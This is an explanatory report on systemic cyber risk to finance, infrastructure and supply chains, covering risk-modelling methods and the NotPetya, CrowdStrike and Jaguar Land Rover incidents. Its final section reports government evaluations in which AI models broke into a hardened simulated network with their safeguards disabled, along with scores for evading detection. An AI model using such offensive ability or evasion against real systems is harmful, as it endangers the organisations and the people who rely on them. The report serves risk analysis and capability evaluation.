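# Frontier AI and systemic cyber risk to critical infrastructure, finance and supply chains

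## How a cyber incident becomes a systemic failure

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that a disruption of computer systems, whether caused by an attack or an accident, impairs something a whole economy relies on, such as payments or electricity. In most cyber incidents, a company loses data or money and its competitors carry on as usual. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these ordinary incidents with a single failure whose effects widen until they become catastrophic. Financial authorities had studied that possibility for some years before 2026, when AI models that are good at hacking gave them a new reason to worry about it.

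The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole. It wants authorities to treat frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as a source of systemic risk (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). The wider argument is that many organisations run on the same software and suppliers, and AI finds and exploits flaws in that software faster than people can repair them, so the ability to keep going and recover matters as much as keeping attackers out. The claim about shared software doesn't depend on AI. The claim about speed is empirical and concerns particular models and the people who use them. The conclusion about recovery is a recommendation, and its strength depends on how far the other two claims hold.

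Suppose a hundred banks use the same program to exchange payment files, and a mistake in the program makes it release files without a password check after one odd sequence of requests. The mistake is a vulnerability. A script that sends the odd sequence and collects the files is an exploit. The vulnerability is a zero-day while the program's maker is unaware of it, and no fix exists yet. Once the maker finds out, it writes a patch, a software update that removes the mistake, and each bank then has to test and install it.

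A frontier AI model can help an attacker at several points. It can search the program's code for the mistake or write the script. The attacker can also wait for the patch and have the model compare the old and new versions, since the changed lines show where the mistake was. A patch therefore protects the banks that install it but, for a while, raises the risk to those that haven't. The maker and the banks can use the same model to look for the mistake before an attacker finds it.

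### What one firm counts

The usual way for a bank to decide what to spend on all this is a conventional risk assessment, which estimates how likely attacks on the bank are and what they would cost it. Wang, Neil and Fenton describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as one of the most popular ways of making that estimate with numbers. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In the simplest case, an analyst multiplies the frequency by the magnitude.

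The frequency of loss depends on how often attackers try and the chance that a given attempt succeeds. That chance depends on whether the attacker's ability exceeds the strength of the defences. The FAIR Institute calls it susceptibility, but some versions of FAIR call it "vulnerability", which is easily confused with flaws in software. The size of a loss is the sum of six components: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and legal judgments, damage to reputation, and lost competitive advantage.

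Suppose a bank expects five serious attempts a year on its payments server and thinks one in ten will succeed, which makes one loss every two years. If a typical loss is $2 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. These inputs are uncertain, so The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, which sets out the method in detail, calls for ranges consisting of a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, wide enough to contain the true value nine times out of ten. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each range, works out the loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. If successful attacks arrive at random at the rate of one every two years, about six in ten of the imaginary years pass without any loss and about one in eleven contains two or more. The bank's directors can use the full set of results to estimate the chance of losing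 more than, say, $5 million in a year.

This is a good method for deciding whether a better firewall is worth its price, but it leaves out two things that matter a great deal for the whole economy.

A risk estimate made with FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) leaves out most of the harm to other people. FAIR has a category for what outsiders do after an incident, such as suing the firm or taking their business elsewhere, but The Open Group instructs analysts to record only what those reactions cost the firm. For example, suppose a payments processor has a 10% chance of a serious outage each year. The outage would cost the processor $2 million directly. It would also cost the shops that depend on the processor $50 million in lost sales, of which they could recover $5 million from the processor under their contracts. The processor would therefore lose $7 million, so it has reason to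 spend up to $700,000 a year on preventing the outage. The processor and the shops together would lose $52 million, which would justify spending up to $5.2 million a year. FAIR excludes the shops' other $45 million in losses even when the analyst applies it correctly.

It also leaves out dependence between firms. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* states that FAIR's risk factors are "assumed to be independently identically distributed". The assumption covers the quantities inside one firm's analysis, not whether banks fail independently of one another. Even inside one firm, it can mislead. When the same flaw hits a hundred firms in the same week, the specialists who clean up after attacks become scarce, and the cost of responding rises just as attacks are succeeding. A simulation that draws frequency and cost separately will understate the losses in such weeks.

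The difficulty is more basic between firms, because the analysis covers only one of them. A careful bank can and should add a scenario in which its main supplier goes down. But the resulting estimate of its own loss won't reflect that the banks it would normally turn to for help are down too, unless the analyst thinks to include this. The Open Group also advises analysts to concentrate on probable scenarios and avoid highly improbable ones. That is reasonable for a firm with a limited budget, but systemic events are rare, so a firm that follows the advice will tend to leave them out.

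### A hundred banks, two ways

If each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of an outage in a given week, on average one bank a week will have an outage.

Suppose first that the outages are independent: what happens at one bank tells you nothing about the others. In about 37 weeks out of 100 no bank has an outage, in another 37 exactly one does, and in about 18 there are two. Larger numbers quickly become very unlikely. The chance of ten or more outages in the same week is

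P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), summed from k = 10 to 100,

which comes to about 8 in 100 million. On those odds one would wait roughly 250,000 years for such a week.

Now suppose that all 100 banks rely on one component, which has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, and that nothing else ever goes wrong. Whenever the component fails, all the banks go down together. Each bank still has a 1% chance of an outage in a given week, and the average is still one outage a week across all the banks. A flawless FAIR analysis of each bank would therefore give the same results in both cases. Yet ten or more simultaneous outages are now about 130,000 times as likely, and happen roughly every two years.

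Correlation between bank outages raises the variance of the number of outages without changing the average. If each of n banks has probability p of an outage, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the average is np and the variance is np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]. For 100 banks, each with a 1% probability of an outage, the variance is 0.99 if the outages are independent (ρ = 0) and 99 if they all come from one shared component (ρ = 1).

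Real banks lie somewhere between these two extremes, but even a small shared risk can make them all fail together. Suppose each bank still has a 1% chance of an outage each week, with nine-tenths of that risk coming from its own troubles and one-tenth, or 0.1%, from a component it shares with the rest. The average is still one outage a week, but all 100 banks now go down together about once every 19 years, almost entirely because of the shared component.

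A hundred outages in one week do more harm than a hundred spread over two years, mostly because of substitutability, the ease with which another provider can take over a service that fails. If one bank's cards stop working, customers can use another card or borrow cash from a friend, but if every bank's cards stop working at once, no other card works and the friend needs the cash too. Harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures because each failure removes a fallback for the others.

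This affects how to interpret the estimates that researchers have begun to make about AI-enabled attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models, each covering one kind of attack, such as ransomware or the disruption of infrastructure. Every model combines four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers first used threat reports and past cases to estimate these quantities for attacks that make little or no use of AI. They then estimated how each quantity would change as AI systems scored better on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. To produce more estimates, the researchers also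 had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked those answers for implausible values. They combined the results using Monte Carlo simulation.

With the AI systems available at the time, estimated total risk rose in seven of the nine risk models. The main reason varied by scenario, with AI increasing the number of attacks in some and making attacks more effective in others. The human experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted a smaller total increase than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The direction of the result is probably sound, and the AI systems of 2026 are much stronger than those the study considered. But the main output is expected damage per year, which was identical for the two banking systems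 above, so it does not show whether victims would be hit one at a time or all together.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, finds the same gap more widely. Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events. Existing mathematical tools can model this dependence. Bayesian networks chart how one event changes the chance of another, and copulas are functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one. The difficulty is finding data for them. Banks have records of their own outages, but there is no long record of a hundred banks going down at once from which to estimate the correlation.

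### Starting from the failure

Because the chance of a joint failure is so hard to estimate, one option is to assume the failure has happened and study what comes next. Resilience is roughly the ability of a system to keep its essential services going through a disruption and to restore them quickly. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (Linkov and Kott, 2018) distinguishes resilience assessments by their starting point. They begin with the system already impaired and examine how fast it recovers. If two systems perform equally well and an attack degrades them equally badly, the more resilient one is the one that has recovered more after a given time.

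The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* defines operational resilience more broadly, as the ability of firms and the financial system to prevent disruptions, respond to them, recover and learn. A regulator has good reasons to want all of that from a bank, but the narrower meaning, which excludes prevention, is more useful for judging the argument about AI. If resilience includes prevention, the claim that resilience matters as much as prevention becomes very hard to test.

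Linkov and Kott give two reasons for the shift in emphasis. In a highly connected system, an analyst would have to trace how the loss of each part affects every other part, which quickly becomes impractical. Threats also change faster than analysts can list them. Linkov and Kott add that each further reduction in risk costs more than the last, so beyond some point an organisation gets more for its money by spending it on recovery. These arguments are persuasive, but Linkov and Kott go too far when they say that hardening systems against identified threats has proved impossible and that the only true defence would be to disconnect them from the internet. By their own account, a system with little robustness, meaning little ability to withstand damage without losing performance, will often fail beyond recovery, so fast recovery itself depends on some robustness.

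Resilience also needs a measure, and the standard one comes from earthquake engineering. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a service over time. Let Q(t) be the percentage of normal service delivered at time t. The disruption begins at t₀ and service is back to normal at t₁. The loss of resilience is then

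R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

On a graph, the total loss of service is the area between full service and actual service. When service drops suddenly and then recovers at a steady rate, this area is a triangle, known as the resilience triangle. If service falls to 40% and recovers steadily over ten days, the triangle is 60 percentage points deep and ten days long. Its area is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point days, equivalent to three full days without service. Halving the recovery time would halve the loss, even with the same initial drop.

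Cyber resilience researchers have largely adopted this idea. According to *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023), most quantitative measures compare the area under the performance curve during an attack with the area during a run without one. By that measure, the system in the example scores 70% over its ten days. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) likewise argues that researchers should run experiments that test systems under attack, with and without a given set of protections, and record how they recover over time, because a fixed probability of failure contains no information about recovery.

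The measure has weaknesses. A weak attack leaves a small triangle however good the defence, so, as *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) points out, the area reflects both the resilience of the system and the strength of the attack. A bank that lost half a day to an unskilled intruder may well be less resilient than one that lost three days to a skilled team. A fair comparison needs the same attack on both. The area also doesn't show how the loss is spread over time. A total outage of three days, a fall to 40% with a ten-day recovery and a fall to 70% with a twenty-day recovery all come to 300, but a hospital administrator would not consider them equivalent. Harm often jumps once an outage passes a certain length, which is why regulators also set impact tolerances, limits on how long or how severe a disruption may be.

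The triangle does not automatically account for dependence either. If each outage among the hundred banks lasts a week, the average loss of service over many years is 1%, whether the banks are independent or share a component. An analyst who averaged the triangles would therefore miss the difference, as would one who averaged the dollars. The difference appears when the analyst draws one curve for the service as a whole and looks at the bad week. Service typically falls to 97% or 98% in a bad week if the banks are independent, but to zero if the shared component fails. Much of the research on cyber resilience concerns a single machine or network, so someone has to choose to measure the whole service. The table assumes they have done so.

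| | Conventional risk assessment | Resilience assessment of a whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | One organisation | A service, such as payments, with all its providers |
| Question asked | How often will this organisation suffer a loss, and how large will it be? | Once the service fails, how much of it do people lose before it returns? |
| Treatment of dependence | Outside the analysis unless someone adds it | Visible, provided that one curve covers all the providers |
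| Measure of success | Lower expected loss per year | Smaller area between full and actual service |
| Typical remedy | Stronger defences, quicker patching, insurance | Spare capacity, a second supplier, manual fallbacks, practised recovery |

The two methods can lead to different conclusions. If all hundred banks move to the same excellent security product, each bank's expected loss may fall, and its analyst will be right to recommend the move. But the banks will then share a new component, and a failure in it could affect all of them at once.

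### How trouble spreads, and what AI may change

The single component in the example represents one route by which an incident becomes systemic. Other routes behave differently enough that it helps to consider them separately.

Shared technology causes common-mode failures, in which many organisations fail at the same time because they depend on the same product or supplier. The organisations don't need to have any dealings with each other. A hospital and a bank can go down in the same minute because both run the same operating system.

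Operational links produce cascades, in which one firm fails and the firms that rely on its services then fail too. Columbia SIPA (2020) gives as its main example the attack on Dyn, whose servers directed web traffic for many popular sites. Users could not reach those sites while the servers were down, although nobody had attacked the sites themselves. Columbia SIPA adds that cascades generally come from attacks that disrupt systems, and much less from data theft. A cascade takes time to spread, which gives firms further along some chance to disconnect or switch suppliers, whereas a common-mode failure may give no warning.

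Loss of confidence can spread between firms that have no technical connection. If people can't get their money out of one bank, customers of a healthy bank may withdraw theirs too. The fear can also outlast the fault, so that withdrawals continue after every server is running again. A curve of service delivered doesn't measure this damage. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Liz Oakes lists loss of confidence among the ways an operational incident spreads through finance, along with operational contagion and financial contagion, in which missed payments and losses pass from firm to firm.

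Welburn and Strong (2021), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, use a slightly different list: cascading failures, common-cause failures and independent failures. Independent failures can be systemic if there are enough of them. The ESRB similarly observes that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. If successful attacks become common enough, some will overlap by chance.

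AI may change the cost, scale and speed of attacks. Cheaper attacks bring in people who previously lacked the skill or the money, and the ESRB expects this to enlarge the pool of potential attackers considerably. In the hundred-bank example, cheaper attacks raise each bank's 1% weekly chance of an outage. Suppose it rises to 3% while the banks remain independent. The expected number of outages triples, from one a week to three. The chance of ten or more in the same week rises more than ten-thousandfold, to about 9 in 10,000, or once every 22 years. AI could therefore cause serious trouble even in an economy with no shared software, but the trouble would be limited, because the chance that all hundred independent banks fail together remains negligible.

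Scale is the number of targets an attacker can handle at once. A flaw in software that a hundred banks use has never meant a hundred simultaneous break-ins, partly because somebody has to adapt the attack to the layout of each bank's network. AI agents that do this work in parallel would make simultaneous break-ins easier and push the correlation between banks upward, towards the case in which they all fail together. In the variance formula, cheaper attacks raise p and larger-scale attacks raise ρ.

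Speed matters because patching takes time. Suppose the hundred banks install a patch at a steady rate over 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into a working exploit, about 33 banks are still vulnerable when they are ready. If they need one day, about 97 are. Speed alone can therefore turn a threat to a third of the sector into a threat to nearly all of it. According to the ESRB, current models reportedly shorten the time between the first use of an exploit and its widespread automated use from weeks to hours. The ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, so this figure describes what the models appear able to do, which laboratory tests can partly check, more than what criminals have done with them so far.

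Faster patching, the obvious response, can cause failures even without an attacker. Banks spend weeks testing patches because updates sometimes break things, and the ESRB warns that frequent, hurried patching of critical systems will itself cause outages. When a supplier sends a faulty update to all its customers at once, the update becomes the shared component that fails, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

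## NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover: how failures spread through suppliers

In 2017, Russian military hackers deliberately spread the NotPetya malware through a software update. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 was an accident. In 2025, an attack on Jaguar Land Rover hurt thousands of firms whose own computers were working normally. None of these failures required a frontier AI model, so they give some idea of how far disruption can spread without one.

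### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, hackers spread malware later named NotPetya through the update servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file taxes. They had broken into the small Ukrainian company that made the program. Customers' computers accepted updates from those servers, so nobody had to click on anything. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military in 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of its intelligence service, the GRU.

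Once inside a firm, NotPetya spread from machine to machine in two ways. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. EternalBlue relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. NotPetya also copied passwords from a computer's memory and used them to log in to other computers. An administrator's password copied from one unpatched machine could therefore give it access to hundreds of patched ones. The malware then scrambled the disk and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. At the American drug maker Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the New Jersey appeals court that later heard the company's insurance dispute.

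Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) traces the damage at the Danish shipping company Maersk to M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa. Staff at terminals in several countries could no longer identify containers, and lorries queued outside. Maersk kept about 150 synchronised copies of the directory that controls who may log in to what, and the malware wiped all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Staff rebuilt the network from that copy. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volumes had fallen by only about a fifth while staff worked by hand.

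The shared component was M.E.Doc, and firms that paid tax in Ukraine could not easily do without this kind of software. Inside Maersk, the irreplaceable component was the directory. Its 150 copies protected it against a server failure but gave almost no protection against malware that could reach them all. The affected firms' customers mostly had alternatives. Other shipping lines were still operating, and when Merck could not make enough of its HPV vaccine, it borrowed doses from the US government's stockpile.

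NotPetya also spread mainly within firms' networks and the private links between them, and did not search the whole internet for targets, so a company with no connection to Ukraine was usually safe. Ukraine came much closer to a general crisis. Greenberg counts more than 22 banks, six power companies, two airports and four hospitals in Kyiv among the victims.

The usual $10 billion estimate of total damage comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish how it calculated the figure. Greenberg also lists losses at six large companies that total about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at Merck and $300 million at Maersk. More than three-quarters of the $10 billion therefore comes from losses he does not itemise, and the figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

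### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows to watch for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules for it. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the rules made Falcon read a 21st piece of data when another part of the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, and a fault that deep in Windows crashes the whole machine. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

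CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start were unable to download the fix. Often someone had to go to the machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed the recovery key. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of the total, but CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that run essential services.

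Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Healthcare lost about $1.9 billion, banking $1.1 billion and airlines $0.9 billion, with airlines losing the most per company. The ESRB also gives a figure above $5 billion and describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history. These losses are modelled, so they depend on assumptions about how long each firm was down.

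Recovery times varied widely. CrowdStrike said 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 25 July, six days after the update. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and reported $380 million in lost revenue. After an airline restarts its computers, its crews and aircraft may still be in the wrong cities. The aviation data company Cirium describes airlines working to recover their schedules in the days after the outage.

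Britain's financial regulator reported milder effects. FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports that consumers suffered minimal harm and that no part of the financial sector was hit harder than the rest. But some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which made the disruption worse. Firms that had already mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly found out where they were exposed.

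The victims all used Falcon, which received its new rules everywhere at once, without a trial on a small group first. For those few days, they depended on staff who could reach each machine. The outage was limited partly because the update did not destroy data and most computers did not run Falcon. It also helped that nobody was working against the repair. CrowdStrike could publish a fix the same day and trust it to keep working, which is rarely possible when an intruder is still in the network.

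### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata group, began on 31 August 2025. JLR responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide (JLR, 2025). Production stopped and restarted in phases from 8 October. It reached normal levels only by mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

Suppliers lost money because JLR stopped ordering parts and fell behind on paying for those it had already received, as the computers that handled invoices were down. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), from 25 September, mentions a backlog of supplier payments that the company was trying to clear. By then some small suppliers had less than a week's cash, according to Reuters reporting cited in BusinessToday's *UK Aids Jaguar Land Rover With £1.5 Billion Guarantee* (2025). The suppliers could not replace JLR as a customer while they waited, because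 a firm that makes sunroofs for one model of Range Rover, for example, can't sell them to another carmaker.

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that the insurance industry set up to rate cyber events on a five-point scale by cost and number of people affected. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the CMC put the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and found that the attack affected more than 5,000 other organisations. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that over half of the cost fell on JLR itself. That leaves less than £950 million of the £1.9 billion for the other organisations, or under £190,000 each on average, though losses will have varied widely between, for example, a small parts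 maker and a large haulier.

The CMC made its estimate in October, when it assumed that full production might not return until January 2026, based on how long JLR had taken to restart after the first Covid lockdown. Production was back about two months sooner, so the estimate may be somewhat high. But JLR's deliveries to dealers between October and December were still 43.3% below the year before, partly because finished cars take time to ship and partly because the company was winding down its old Jaguar models. JLR's accounts show £196 million of direct cyber costs for July to September, and JLR (2026) reports another £64 million for the following quarter. Neither figure includes the lost profit on cars it didn't build.

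The damage showed up in national statistics. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. Some of the fall came from restructuring at commercial vehicle plants. Over the whole quarter, the fall took 0.06 points off growth, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, and the economy still grew by 0.1%. In the three months to October, GDP fell by 0.1%, and vehicle manufacturing was the largest single cause. By November JLR was near full output, and GDP grew by 0.3% that month, according to RSM UK's *UK GDP*.

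On 28 September, ministers announced a guarantee for a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR. This type of guarantee typically covers up to 80% of the lenders' risk and involves no direct government lending, according to the UK government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. Mahajan (2025), in *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*, reports that the business secretary, Peter Kyle, ordered the export credit agency to provide it although the deal fell outside the agency's usual criteria. JLR was expected to support its suppliers, which Kyle later argued was faster than the government helping lower-tier suppliers directly, according to a summary of his letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025).

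Yet the loan was still undrawn on 30 June 2026 (JLR, 2026). When an MP asked in March how much of the guarantee had been used in the wider supply chain, the reply contained no figure (McDonald, 2026, *Jaguar Land Rover*). The guarantee may have helped by reassuring JLR's other lenders, but it did not fund suppliers. More direct help came from the company's own £500 million scheme, which paid qualifying suppliers when JLR scheduled production rather than after delivery. JLR ended the disruption by restarting its factories, after first restoring invoicing and its parts warehouse.

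The Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shutdown stopped short of a general crisis because nearly everything around the carmaker still worked. Banks were open and willing to lend, and JLR signed a £2 billion short-term bridge loan within three weeks of the shutdown. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) nonetheless called this a "Category 3 systemic event". Insurance Day's *Cyber Monitoring Centre launches categorisation system* reports that the CMC would have put the CrowdStrike outage in category 3 as well, because it lacked the impact to be truly systemic. The category is evidently based on an event's size, not on whether a service the whole economy relies on has failed.

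### The suppliers behind the suppliers

About 700 British firms supply JLR, according to the car magazine Autocar. The CMC counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, but that figure includes hauliers and other local businesses as well as parts makers, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a list of the 700 suppliers would have missed most of the firms that lost money.

A firm can also struggle to see which failures in its supply chain might stop it. It has contracts with its direct suppliers and can ask them questions, but it usually has no contract with the companies that supply them and often doesn't know their names. Suppose a bank hires two payroll companies so that one can cover for the other, and both keep their records with the same data centre. The bank's list shows two separate suppliers, but it would lose both if the data centre failed. A supplier's size is also a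 poor guide to how much damage its failure could do. Hardly anyone at Maersk's headquarters would have named an accounting program in Odessa as a danger to ports on other continents.

Software has many more of these hidden layers, mainly because of open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and build on for free. A hospital's records system and a bank's payment system do different jobs, but both have to encrypt data and log events. Programmers seldom write such parts from scratch when thousands of others have already tested a free version. They import a package, which imports other packages, and so on. Two programs from unrelated companies and industries can therefore end up with much the same code in their lowest layers.

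In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool for the programming language Java, that let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to log a particular line of text. Google's researchers found that more than 17,000 packages in the main public collection of Java code, about 4% of the total, depended on the flawed component. In an earlier and broader count, the flaw lay more than one level down in the chain of dependencies for over 80% of the affected packages, so a company could have checked every component its programmers had chosen and still missed it.

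Regulators have begun to ask for better records of what firms depend on. EU law requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the register may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components, and that some institutions are exempt from keeping one. A full list of each program's components would help considerably when someone discloses a flaw, but it would help less if a firm has no alternative to the affected software. JLR presumably knows who makes its parts, yet a fire at one major component supplier still cut its output in the spring of 2026.

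### How insurers model a bad day

*A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) explains that insurers have become fairly confident about pricing everyday losses, such as a ransomware attack confined to one client, but are much less sure about events that hit many clients at once. Cyber insurance is too young to have a long record of claims, and the risk is hard to spread. A home insurer can balance houses in Florida against houses in Norway, but a cyber insurer's clients in every country and industry run much the same technology, such as Windows.

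Insurers call this build-up of linked losses accumulation, and they study it with scenarios. The modeller picks an event, such as the failure of a widely used product, and works out which clients depend on the product, how many would go down and for how long. The modeller then applies the terms of each client's policy to its loss. Many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, and all have an upper limit. The insurer's loss is the sum of the payments to all clients.

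Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each paying £10,000 a year, for £100 million in annual premiums. If 2,000 of them run the failed product, 40% of those stay down beyond the waiting period and the average claim is £250,000, the insurer owes £200 million, or two years' premiums, for a single incident. The estimate depends on the 2,000 figure, which an insurer will probably set too low if it asks clients only about their direct suppliers.

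*Bashe Attack* (2019), by the insurance market Lloyd's, the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies and several insurance companies, describes a hypothetical global ransomware attack. The ransomware arrives by email, forwards itself to each victim's contacts and encrypts the data on 30 million devices within a day. In the most severe version, the attack affects more than 600,000 businesses and costs the world economy $193 billion, of which insurers pay $27 billion. In the mildest version, the loss is $85 billion and insurers pay $10 billion.

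An insurer can use a scenario like this to test whether it would survive the event, and to see which assumptions matter most and who would bear the cost. In the severe version, 86% of the loss is uninsured. The scenario can't establish how likely the event is, because the modellers chose the event. The range from $85 billion to $193 billion spans the mild and severe versions. It isn't a statistical margin of error, and the loss in another version could fall outside it. Even the mild version costs more than eight times the usual figure for NotPetya, so the scenario extrapolates far beyond anything insurers had seen when it came out.

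The insured share also depends on policy wording that courts may have to interpret. Merck's insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war when they refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, and the New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Lloyd's had told its cyber insurers in 2022 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Leiserson describes a proposal by James Burns of the insurer CFC to define such exclusions with a severity scale like the CMC's, so that a policy could exclude a category 5 event. Clients would then know what their policies covered, but the largest losses would fall on them or on the government.

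### What AI could change in each chain

The hackers behind NotPetya needed skilled people to break into the company that made M.E.Doc and to build malware that spread so well. AI could reduce the skilled labor both jobs require, and could help attackers search for other obscure programs with many users who can't easily avoid them. If it let malware adapt to different kinds of networks, it could also remove one limit on the damage. But NotPetya's Windows exploit was already public, and much of its remaining spread relied on stolen passwords, so better discovery of zero-days would have added little to that attack. Even if the attackers had used AI, some firms would still have needed M.E.Doc to pay their taxes, and Maersk would still have benefited from having one copy of its directory that the malware couldn't reach.

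Frontier AI would probably add to the risk of failures like CrowdStrike's indirectly, because more hurried patching would mean more faulty updates. The FCA advises firms to consider releasing updates to one group of users at a time, which would have contained the damage in July 2024 but leaves the later groups exposed for longer. AI may also help suppliers test updates. A model reading the code could well catch a mistake like CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 inputs and 21. But once millions of machines won't start, the speed of repair depends mostly on how many people can get to them.

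The main danger is that several attacks like the one on JLR could happen at once. Computer Weekly links that attack to a loose collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, and related gangs often get in by telephoning staff and persuading them to give access. AI can imitate voices and make such calls in large numbers. In September 2025, a parts maker that also supplied another carmaker still had some income, and lenders and ministers had only one large company to rescue. If three carmakers had stopped production in the same month, many more suppliers would have lost all their customers, and the government would have been asked for several guarantees like the £1.5 billion one. AI would have much less effect on how long each supplier could stay in business, which would still depend on its cash, its lenders and how soon the carmakers paid their bills.

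## Claude Mythos Preview and what AI models can attack

How many companies one gang could attack at once depends partly on how much of the work an AI model can do without help. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to attack. AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

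The network, called Zero Energy, is a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks and defences) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. The range has separate zones for office work, administration and research, with automated protection on its machines. Its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research zone.

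Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only months older, failed every time. Yet in July Sol had the best result on an easier AISI range, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

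Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this one network. If the true rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about what share of real networks would be compromised, because all twelve runs were against the same software with the same mistakes.

Some features of the test made the models' job easier. A router error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and a Windows feature that protects login details was off because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Most importantly, nobody was watching the network for intruders. However, Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI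 calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) because the models behaved in ways that suggested they could do more.

This test had no defenders, which is probably the largest difference between it and a real attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, scores GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. Astra was far better than Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection. A bank with a competent security team on duty at night therefore keeps much of its protection, though a sunroof maker with one IT manager probably never had that protection.

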